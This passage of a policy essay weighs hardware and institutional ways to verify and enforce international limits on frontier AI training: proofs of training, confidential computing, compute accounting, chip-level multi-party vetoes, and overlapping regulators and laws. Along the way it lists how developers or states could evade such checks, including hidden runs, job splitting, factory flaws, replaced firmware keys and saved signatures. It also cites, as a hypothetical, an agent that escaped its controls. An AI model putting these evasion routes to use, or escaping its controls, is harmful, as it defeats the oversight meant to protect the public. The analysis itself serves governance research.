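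The final proof in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in under a fifth of a second. Producing a proof takes much longer. At 17 seconds for every 2,048 tokens, one machine would need over 3,000 years to cover the 12 trillion tokens in the example. Ten thousand machines could do it in about four months, but proving updates to all the weights would take roughly ten times as much work, and larger models would add more.

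The figures for *zkLLMPoT* come from timing the main operations separately on 512-token passages, not from timing one complete proof. The 13-billion-parameter model is also far below frontier scale, since some open-weight models released in 2025 had about a trillion parameters. *NanoZK* (2026) gives a time of about two minutes for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but this figure is even less solid because it is projected from measurements on smaller components.

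Liang and colleagues' method suits OpenAI's proposal for limits based on perplexity much better than it suits a compute cap, which it can't enforce because it doesn't show how much computation went into the weights. A developer could prove its model's perplexity on text a rival chose, and the rival would no longer have to trust the developer's internal code. But the developer could still hide a better model and submit a worse one.

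### When a state has the chips

Confidential computing is cheaper than cryptographic proof and already commercially available, but it is hard to rely on for verifying large runs when the party under inspection owns the chips. Cloud customers use it mainly to keep the cloud company's software from accessing their data. A treaty would also have to account for physical tampering, since the owner could be a government with a laboratory for taking chips apart.

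*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. It rates commercial attestation "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Attestation that could resist a state with physical access still needs research and development, as do proofs of training and tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms built into chips, and that it would take another four years for enough of those chips to enter use. That makes five and a half to eight years, which is too slow for a pause that has to begin soon.

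Ansari finds that the protected area on Nvidia's AI chips doesn't yet cover work spread across several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands. Such hardware also has a poor security record. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protected-computing technologies in 2024.

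Ansari's most useful distinction is between three kinds of attacker. A company trying to avoid a rule will mostly look for flaws in the software, which existing protections can largely handle. A well-funded criminal group might extract keys by measuring a chip's power use. A state could open and alter individual chips, but hardly thousands of them. It would do better to plant a flaw in the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip.

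Ansari concludes that the hardware can be breakable as long as an attack leaves traces that inspectors can find. Nuclear inspectors use seals in the same way. This is a sensible standard for attacks on individual chips, but it offers less protection against flaws from the factory, which show no sign of tampering.

The separate monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues describe would avoid some of these problems, because engineers could design them for security instead of speed and both sides could examine them. But they observe a chip only from outside, so they measure its work less precisely.

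### Undeclared work

The main objection to all these techniques is that a true statement about one training run reveals nothing about another run that the developer never mentioned. A developer could prove that its declared model used 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP while training a much larger one on other chips.

The best way to rule out secret runs is compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a data centre's operator would verify everything its chips did and compare the total with what they could have done. If almost no capacity is left over, there was no room for a secret run. Power meters help too, because hidden work would make the declared work look unnecessarily slow or the chips' power use unexpectedly high.

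Inspectors would have to account for nearly all of a large cluster's computation to rule out a breach of the cap. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If inspectors account for 95% of that, the remaining 5% is about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the cap. They would need to account for about 97% to rule out a breach within 90 days, and more than 99% to rule out one spread over a year. For the 10^24 FLOP cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, even the 90-day figure would be 99.7%.

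Such precision is hard to achieve because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. An operator may honestly declare a run as 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors who didn't know this would find the gap suspicious, and a cheating operator could use the same explanation to hide a secret run. Compute accounting is therefore much better at ruling out a secret run that needs most of a cluster than one that needs a few percent of it. It also covers only known data centres.

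### The maker of the trusted hardware

These techniques would make it riskier to lie about declared work, but a small hidden project could still escape them. They do more to limit the power of inspectors. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) points out that an auditor could learn only the results of agreed tests and still be sure that the tests ran correctly. An inspector who knows only that a run was under the cap cannot leak the developer's methods to a favoured rival.

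Some of that power moves to whoever makes the hardware. In Shavit's scheme, the chipmaker approves the software that records the hashes, so it could secretly let a favoured customer run a version that records nothing. Nvidia could do this for an American company and Huawei for a Chinese one, and neither government has much reason to trust the other's supplier.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a separate processor to each AI chip, inside a sealed case, to act as the trusted third party. Anyone could examine the processor's design, and all the parties would monitor its supply chain. This would make it harder to plant a secret flaw, but someone would still have to issue security updates. If the processor only reported what the chip had done, whoever controlled the updates could deceive the parties but not force them to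 do anything. However, the proposal would also let the processor block work that breaks the rules, so whoever sets the rules could stop a developer's training.

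## Multi-party vetoes over frontier compute

One way to limit the power to block a chip is to divide it among parties that don't trust each other. A multi-party veto is a rule that an action, such as a large training run, needs the consent of several independent parties. Some bank vaults similarly open only when two employees use their keys. Several researchers propose building the rule into AI chips, so that a developer without enough signatures from the parties couldn't use the chips even if it ignored the agreement.

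### How a chip can require permission

A security circuit on the chip would hold the public keys of the parties whose consent the chip requires. Each party would keep a matching private key and use it to sign permissions. The circuit could check a signature against the public key, but nobody could forge one without the private key.

When the chip needs a permission, it generates a random number, and its owner sends that number to the key-holders. The chip accepts only signatures on its latest number, so the owner can't reuse an old permission. Once enough signatures arrive, the circuit tops up an allowance, which falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new permission.

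Ansari describes two designs that limit a chip when permission doesn't arrive. In one, the chip stops working, because thousands of small circuits each control a piece of logic it needs. Ten thousand of these circuits would use less than 1% of the transistors on an H100. In the other, called offline licensing, the chip slows to 1% of its normal speed, so a 90-day training run would take about 25 years.

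The expiry date lets the key-holders stop a chip without sending it anything. An owner could block a stop order by disconnecting the chip from the network, but a disconnected chip can't renew its permission either. However, a developer caught just after a renewal can carry on until the permission expires. With three-month permissions, a developer caught cheating in the fourth month could continue into the seventh, past the six-month limit in the running example. Weekly permissions would reduce that extra time to a week at most.

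Short permissions make accidental shutdowns more likely. If three parties must all sign every week, and each has a 1% chance of missing a given week because of a technical fault, the chips have a 79% chance of stopping at least once in a year. The parties could instead renew four-week permissions every week, which would allow time to fix most faults, but a deliberate stop could take up to four weeks.

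### Three ways to divide the switch

Petrie and colleagues would add a processor to each chip. It could follow rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states, such as a rule that several states must approve each large training run. The processor would also block the chip unless it received regular firmware (built-in software) updates, for example every three months. If someone opened the case, the chip could destroy itself by blowing tiny fuses, but Petrie and colleagues would keep that mechanism separate so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

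*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes joint approval of individual training runs, in which chips would start a large run only once all the parties had signed. Belfield expects five to ten companies to matter at the frontier, each with one or two such runs a year, so the parties would face 5 to 20 decisions a year.

Approving individual runs requires some way to recognise them. Ansari cites a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, could have presented its training as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. A developer could split a run this way to keep each job below the size that needs approval, unless the chips or inspectors could link the jobs.

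Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a simpler scheme in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones, would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation, all provided signatures once a week. The scheme would be meant to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Buterin prefers legal liability for harm, and would add this scheme only if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

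| | Petrie and colleagues | Belfield | Buterin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signatures allow | Whatever the rules specify, such as a large run | One large training run | All covered chips to run for a week |
| Who signs | Anyone from the owner to a quorum of states | All parties to the agreement | Three international bodies |
| If a signature is missing | The chip blocks the restricted work | The run doesn't start | Every covered chip stops |
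| Could signers favour one developer? | Yes, unless the rules prevent it | Yes | Only with difficulty |

### Why signing for everyone limits favouritism

If a company captured all the key-holders, and each permission named a particular run or chip, the key-holders could approve the company's work and refuse its rivals', perhaps citing safety. In Buterin's scheme, the same signature works on every chip, so they couldn't stop the rivals without stopping the company too. The design would also make it hard for governments to exempt their armed forces, as they usually do in safety laws.

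The key-holders could still cheat by sending the signature privately to one company and publishing nothing. As an optional safeguard, Buterin suggests that chips accept a signature only with a zero-knowledge proof that it has appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. This safeguard should probably be compulsory, because the protection against favouritism works only if everyone can get the signature.

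A signature meant for every chip also can't contain a random number from each one. An owner could therefore leave some chips idle, save the weekly signatures and use them to run those chips during a pause. To prevent this, each chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't turn back.

The larger drawback is that the key-holders can't punish one developer without punishing everyone. Refusing to sign would stop the violator's training run, but also the companies that had kept the agreement and every business that relied on their models, so the key-holders might well let a modest violation pass. A single signature that covers all developers suits a general pause in an emergency much better than routine enforcement.

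### How many signatures to require

Requiring more signatures makes it harder to approve a dangerous run but easier to block a sound one. Under a k-of-n threshold, an action can proceed once any k of n key-holders have signed. Suppose each of five independent key-holders has a 10% chance of being captured and therefore signing for a dangerous run, and a 10% chance of refusing a sound run without good reason.

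If the rule requires three signatures, a dangerous run gets through when at least three key-holders are captured. The chance of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

A sound run fails when at least three refuse, which is equally likely. The same method gives the figures for the other thresholds.

| Signatures required | Dangerous run approved | Sound run blocked |
|---|---|---|
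| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to approve a dangerous run than to block a sound one. If developers propose both kinds equally often, four-of-five is better than three-of-five when a wrong approval does more than 9 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Five-of-five is better than four-of-five only when it does more than 729 times as much. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would put the ratio higher than that. But requiring unanimity would block two sound runs in five, which would give states a strong reason to leave, so it might protect very little in practice.

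These figures depend heavily on the key-holders' independence. If one government secretly controls three of the five keys, it alone decides the outcome under a three-of-five rule, and the chance of approving a dangerous run rises from 0.9% to 10%. A four-of-five rule would require approval from both the government and at least one of the other two key-holders, so the chance would be 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²), or 1.9%.

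One party can control several key-holders without formal authority over them. Three agencies from three countries may depend on the same ally for their intelligence, or use signing equipment with the same flaw. The parties to an agreement should therefore choose key-holders that answer to different governments and buy their equipment from different suppliers. Adding more keys within one alliance would achieve much less.

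Key-holders also need a basis for their decisions. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, suggests that chips could attest that a model had passed a safety evaluation. This would help only to the extent that the evaluation measured danger.

### Consent to run and consent to stop

If a run needs signatures from three of five key-holders, any three can stop it by refusing to sign. A rule that lets any three order a stop gives them the same power, but the two rules differ when key-holders don't respond. If a cyberattack cuts off three of the five, chips that need consent to run will stop when their permissions expire, while chips that run until ordered to stop will continue, because the two remaining key-holders are too few to give the order.

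The United Nations Security Council shows the weakness of letting individual members veto a decision to stop something. To act on anything substantial, the council needs nine of its 15 votes and no vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. In February 2022 eleven members supported a resolution deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but Russia vetoed it. An AI council on which the United States and China could each veto an order to stop would have the same problem, because either could protect its own companies.

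The effect of a veto system depends partly on whether silence counts as a veto. In June 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting meetings of the UN Security Council. The council did not count absence as a veto, so it could recommend military help for South Korea without Soviet consent. Under Buterin's rule, an absent party would block everything.

Giving many people a veto can paralyse decision-making, as it did in Poland's parliament, the Sejm. From the mid-17th century, a single deputy could use the liberum veto to end a session and cancel everything it had passed. If 150 deputies each had an independent 1% chance of objecting, a session would fail 78% of the time. Foreign powers bribed deputies to object, and during the reign of Augustus III (1733–63) only one session passed any laws. Poland abolished the veto in 1791, but its neighbours had divided up the whole country by 1795.

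In both examples, inaction left existing conditions in place. A war continued in the Security Council case, and the Polish state stayed weak. If AI chips need consent to run, inaction would instead shut down computers that companies and governments use every day. That gives the parties a reason to settle disputes quickly, but it also lets any party with a veto demand something unrelated in return for its consent. China could refuse to renew permissions until the United States lowered its tariffs, or the United States could do the same to China.

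A mixed rule would reduce this danger. New training runs above a high threshold would need consent to start, while chips that serve existing models would keep running unless several parties agreed to stop them. A deadlock would then delay new models without interrupting services. Petrie and colleagues consider similar rules that would permanently allow certain kinds of work. However, the chips would have to distinguish training from other work, and developers would have a strong incentive to disguise training.

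### What exists and what would take years

Ansari rates joint cryptographic approval of training runs "speculative", the lowest of his four grades, because no prototype exists. Nobody has settled how to choose the key-holders, how to manage their keys or what should happen when a key-holder doesn't respond. He rates off-switches built into chips one grade higher because they look technically plausible, though they still need research and development.

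Some of the parts needed are already on sale. The H100 loads only firmware with a valid signature, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. As with attestation, it is harder to secure a chip against a government that owns it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists privacy, cost and the variety of chips and networks among the open problems.

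Chips already in use would stay outside the system. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, and every new chip has the switch from a certain date. Older chips would still provide half the total after one year and a quarter after two. Their share would take about three years and four months to fall to 10%, and until then the key-holders couldn't achieve even the lower end of Buterin's target of 90–99%. It would take twice as long to fall to 1%. These delays would come on top of the years needed to develop the switch.

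Even a small share could be dangerous, because a cluster of 100,000 old H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP, the cap in the earlier example, in about three days. A firmware update could add an off-switch to some existing chips much sooner, because it would use security hardware they already have, but their owners would have to install it. The parties would need to register and inspect the remaining old chips or retire them.

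The whole approach may also work only for a limited time. Chip companies could adopt the switch fairly easily now because so few of them make advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this concentration could weaken by about 2032, or by about 2036 on a more optimistic view. If work on the switch had started in 2026, it would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034 under his timetable. Buterin calls his own scheme a stopgap because he expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer does now.

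### Who really holds the switch

The key-holders have formal control over the chips but would depend on the companies that make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the items that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominate the manufacture of the most advanced processors. They rely on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

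PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI, claims in *Building the Pause Button* that ASML's chipmaking machines have remote kill-switches, mostly in case China invades Taiwan. It concludes that in some ways the pause button already exists. Such switches could stop new chips from being made, but they would not stop a training run on chips already in a data centre.

This concentration makes a shared veto easier to build, but it also gives supply-chain companies, and the governments that can pressure them, some control that doesn't appear on any list of key-holders. A designer could plant a hidden flaw, as with monitoring hardware, or a factory could supply its own government's army with a batch of chips that lack the circuit. All-or-none signing would not prevent either, since it restricts only the people who sign permissions.

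The company that signs the firmware may have the most power, because if a firmware update can change which public keys the chip accepts, the company can replace the key-holders' keys with its own. Suppose three-of-five signing limits the risk of approving a dangerous run to 0.9%, but there is a 10% chance that someone captures the firmware signer. The combined risk is 1 − (0.991 × 0.9), or about 10.8%, which removes almost all the benefit of the five keys.

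Engineers could write the public keys permanently into the chip so that no update can change them. But then nobody could replace a key if a thief copied it or a government captured its holder. It would be better to require the same key-holders to approve firmware updates, perhaps with a higher threshold than for training runs. They would also have to examine each update closely enough to notice a hidden change, which is much harder than signing it.

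A government can already stop any data centre on its territory by cutting off the electricity or sending the police. Joint signing would also let other parties stop it from abroad. The host government could respond by seizing the chips and trying to disable the circuit. But the chips might be useless to it without permissions until it succeeded, so the attempt would be worthwhile mainly for a state with a good laboratory and time to spare.

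China is the hardest case because it makes some of its own advanced chips. A workable agreement would need Chinese and American chips to have the same key-holders, and experts from both countries to examine both designs, since neither country has much reason to trust the other's suppliers. If only American chips had the switch, the scheme would restrain the United States and its customers but leave Chinese chips unrestricted.

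### Divided control or a switch waiting for an owner

Supporters argue that joint signing gives rivals a credible way to stop without trusting any one of them, because nobody could restart a halted run alone. Developers would hardly notice the system while the key-holders kept signing, and Buterin thinks the mere ability to pause would do developers little harm. He also thinks limits that apply equally to everyone are safer than a plan for the United States to win the race and then impose limits on China.

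Building the switch takes years and the consent of many companies, but critics worry that once it exists, someone who wanted control would only need to change who held the keys. Ansari warns that it could be captured and abused, as critics fear a central regulator would be, and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, cannot switch off nuclear facilities remotely. Ball notes that people can reasonably object to any group having absolute control over AI, and dividing the keys would not answer that objection.

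Past uses of trusted hardware give critics some support. A commenter on *On TEEs for Privacy Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* recalls that for decades companies used such hardware to restrict copying and protect their business models against their own customers, and concludes that "nothing good can be built on this foundation". That conclusion goes too far, since the same technology also protects customers' data in the cloud. But when companies used it to restrict copying, the hardware served whoever controlled its keys, which is the critics' main point.

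Buterin expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumer devices. This seems a weak safeguard, because phones and laptops already contact their makers' servers most days. If a laptop can eventually do what a supercomputer does now, the key-holders will also have a serious reason to ask for the scheme to cover consumer devices. The agreement would need, from the start, firm limits on changing its rules.

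The critics are right that dividing control does not remove it. When enough key-holders agree, they can force an unwilling developer to stop, and the developer can't opt out because the requirement is built into its chips. Together, the key-holders are a central authority over that developer. Supporters can fairly reply that an authority is much harder to abuse when it needs four independent signatures instead of a single order. The reply fails if one government can pressure most of the signers or replace their keys through a firmware update, so the parties should settle both questions before anyone builds the switch into millions of chips.

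## Polycentric and federated oversight

Independent bodies can also oversee AI developers without making decisions together. Under polycentric oversight, several bodies have overlapping responsibilities and none has authority over the others, so a company that satisfies one may still have to answer to another. Federated oversight adds an agreement to share standards or findings, while each body keeps its own powers. Unlike the shared off-switch, weak forms of both already exist for AI.

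### What the Ostroms found

In 1961 the political economist Vincent Ostrom, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, answered a common complaint that American cities and their suburbs had too many governments. They called these metropolitan areas polycentric because they had many centres of decision that were formally independent but took account of one another. A town could compete with its neighbours, buy services from them or take them to court. In the 1970s the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife, and her colleagues studied policing in 80 metropolitan areas and found that departments rarely duplicated each other's work. Small departments often did better on patrol, while crime laboratories benefited from scale.

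Those towns had a state legislature and courts to settle their disputes, but rival countries have nothing as strong. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) is closer to the AI problem. She studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems whose users had avoided ruining them, some for centuries, by making and enforcing their own rules. She found eight design principles that the lasting systems shared, at least six of which matter for AI.

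| Ostrom's principle | How well it fits AI |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource | Fairly well while few companies can train frontier models, but newcomers keep arriving |
| Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Badly, since AI may affect billions of people and a few companies and governments write the rules |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Partly, since rivals could appoint inspectors jointly but companies now choose their own embedded evaluators |
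| Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences | Well for late reports, badly for a breach that brings a decisive lead |
| Governments let users make their own rules | Badly where antitrust law forbids developers to agree on a pause |
| Large systems consist of smaller ones in layers | Well, since states, countries and international groups already make rules |

The commons Elinor Ostrom studied were mostly local, changed slowly and were visible to their users. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule of 1517 let residents send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. Anyone could count the cows, and a family that cheated would see its neighbours every day. A secret AI training run is much harder to detect, and most of the people it endangers live elsewhere.

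Ostrom, Thomas Dietz and Paul Stern wrote in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (2003) that a commons is easier to govern when monitoring is cheap, change is moderate, users talk often and they can keep outsiders out. AI developers meet only the condition of frequent communication reasonably well, and mainly within one country. Ostrom's principles are therefore better evidence that people can govern themselves without a central authority than that AI developers will do so.

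### Private auditors with a public licence

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the goals of regulation and private regulators compete to achieve them. A government might cap the rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI approves. It would license regulators that could show they kept banks under the cap, and require every bank to hire one. The regulator could write rules, inspect and collect fines, or build software that samples the bank's transactions automatically. Hadfield and Clark think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, while industry bodies lack a democratic mandate to make choices about values. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the question.

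A company would look for the most lenient regulator. To address this, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the first version of the proposal, proposes that private regulators lose their licences if they fall short of public goals. They would therefore compete on things such as price and convenience, not on how well they achieved those goals.

Judging regulators by their results works for fraud, which happens often enough to measure, but poorly for catastrophes. Suppose that companies under a strict regulator have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and those under a lax one have a 5% chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 77% chance. The government couldn't tell them apart by results, so it would have to judge their methods, which requires the expertise it wanted the regulators to provide.

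Changing who pays the auditor may help more. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. An auditor chosen and paid by an AI developer has the same conflict of interest, though AI risk is harder to measure than smokestack emissions.

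Ball proposes protecting companies from some lawsuits if they volunteer for private oversight. He wants the oversight to cover whole companies instead of individual models, because a company's practices matter too. He was a fellow at Fathom, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names as the source of a California bill with a similar design.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed that bill on 9 September 2026, but the final text is much weaker than either proposal. According to the statute in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess AI risks. These auditors may accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, but it can't depend on the result. They must report on their methods and funding every year. The agency must also bring together engineers from competing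 AI companies and safety experts to help identify standards.

Developers do not have to hire one of these auditors, and those that do get no immunity, because in a lawsuit over harm the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version, described by the California State Assembly, would have created a state commission to write minimum standards and stricter ones for advanced safety, but the legislature dropped the commission.

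A companion law, AB 1405, regulates anyone who audits whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. These auditors must register with the state from 1 January 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which they have an interest that would impair their independence. The state can remove violators from the registry and refer them to the attorney general. The digest mentions no cooling-off period after the audit, whereas OpenAI's rules for its own assessors include one.

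California has regulated auditors before requiring anyone to use them. Building a trustworthy profession first is reasonable, but these laws won't restrain a developer that wants to race.

A federal draft from June 2026 would have gone further. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that developers with the most powerful models and more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. If an auditor caught every violation, that schedule would just meet the six-month limit on detection lag in the running example. But the auditors would check compliance with a company's own safety plan, which might not cover pace. The penalty of up to $1 million a day could reach $365 million a year, which would be a severe loss for a company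 near the revenue threshold but tolerable for the leading companies.

### Overlapping laws

Developers that sell their models widely already answer to several governments. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover frontier developers, and the European Union and China have their own rules. The table compares four of these regimes.

| Law | Who oversees it | Main duties | Strongest penalties |
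|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office of the European Commission | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable models | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; withdrawal of a model from the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | State emergency office and attorney general | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
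| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | New office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Mainly the Cyberspace Administration | Assess security and register services that could influence public opinion | Suspension of the service |

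China's AI rules are more specific than Western critics of regulation tend to assume. Hadfield and Clark describe a technical standard that requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions a model should refuse and 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. Many of the rules concern political control, including a duty to uphold "core socialist values", and none limits the pace of development. But the rules show that Beijing can impose technical tests on its companies. It can also observe those companies from within, because Chinese law requires them to maintain Communist Party organisations.

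Overlapping reporting rules take up companies' time, since one incident could require separate reports to regulators in California, New York and the European Union. They also let regulators check a company's honesty, if the regulators compare the reports. If a developer tells New York's regulator within three days that an agent escaped its controls, and then describes a minor software fault to California's, either regulator can ask why the two accounts differ.

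### The fight over state laws

The Trump administration wants one national standard for AI. Its March 2026 legislative framework holds that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). A December 2025 executive order had already told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Congress has been less willing to override the states, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

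Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, told a panel that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that he also thinks inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses. These arguments are good for AI products in general but much weaker for frontier development, because frontier laws cover only a handful of very large companies, which can afford the lawyers.

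On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can learn from. He criticised a provision in the proposed Frontier AI Act that would override state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". The June draft would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years.

For polycentric oversight, the most important detail of a federal law is whether it sets a ceiling or a floor. A floor lets states demand more, while a ceiling replaces even stricter state rules, so whoever captures the federal regulator captures oversight for the whole country. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, began as a ceiling on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan,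 released an outline that turned it into a floor.

Her party will control both houses from January. She may advance the new version without her Republican co-author, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, a scenario close to what the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories fear most. Someone would still have to decide which state laws are "more protective". A law that demands faster reports but accepts weaker audits could be judged either way.

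A floor would not protect states from informal pressure. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

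### A network with no power to compel

The main federated arrangement between countries is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name a year later. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as the AI institutes of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK coordinates the network, which does not include China.

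Most of its work so far concerns how to test models. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge. According to Singapore AISI, they recorded settings such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers. These settings can change a model's score, so countries need to agree on them before comparing results. A limit that took effect at a certain score would also require this agreement.

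For the second joint test, the members translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models in ten languages to see whether the models' safeguards still worked outside English. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. A third test examined AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) lists Kiswahili among its eight translations. The best practical argument for having members with different languages and concerns is that testers in California might never have found such gaps.

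In practice, however, the members are not equal. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) classifies the multilingual test as an "extractive collaboration" for Kenya. Singapore led the work and ran the models on its own platform. Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. A member in that position contributes knowledge but can't independently check the leader's conclusions.

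The network also can't order a developer to submit a model or a member to act on a bad result. It completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, but evaluators don't have to follow it. Because the network has so little power, it is very unlikely to become a central authority or to stop a race.

### One body or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of treaties to examine whether one international body would govern AI better than many. They don't reach a simple verdict, but they think a badly designed central body could be worse than none because it would block better attempts.

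A central body has more power than several separate ones and costs less to take part in. The World Trade Organization's rules are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Separate bodies can also work against each other for years. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to agree to phase those down. Poor countries and charities can't afford to attend many forums, and each forum needs its own AI experts, who are scarce.

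Smaller groups reach agreement faster. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round of talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. A treaty on AI that took that long would arrive after several generations of models. Negotiators also tend to weaken the rules in large agreements to get everyone to sign, whereas a smaller group can accept stricter ones.

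Cihon and colleagues think centralisation could make capture either more or less likely. A single body is easier to lobby because lobbyists have only one target. But when there are several bodies, a large company can lobby all of them, while its critics may have to choose. Forum shopping, in which a party takes an issue to whichever body suits it best, can also help or harm. Campaigners frustrated with slow talks on landmines moved to a new forum and got a treaty. Rich countries moved intellectual property disputes between organisations, eventually to the World Trade Organization, despite protests from poorer countries.

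Both points depend on whether a developer must satisfy every overseer or can choose one. Suppose five independent overseers each have a 10% chance of being captured, like the key-holders in the earlier example. If the developer must satisfy all five, the chance that all are captured is 0.001%. If it can choose one, the chance that at least one is captured is 41%. Five overseers can therefore be much safer or much more dangerous than one. Ball's certifiers and regulatory markets let developers choose, so they depend on government to keep the worst overseer honest. Laws that apply wherever a company sells its models require it to satisfy every overseer.

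The paper dates from 2020, when few governments had AI rules, but the disagreement continues. In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced cyber abilities and to keep a register of incidents. Days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A register is a good candidate to be run centrally, because everyone benefits from seeing all the incidents in one place and its keeper doesn't need the power to stop anyone.

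### What the second regulator missed on the 737 MAX

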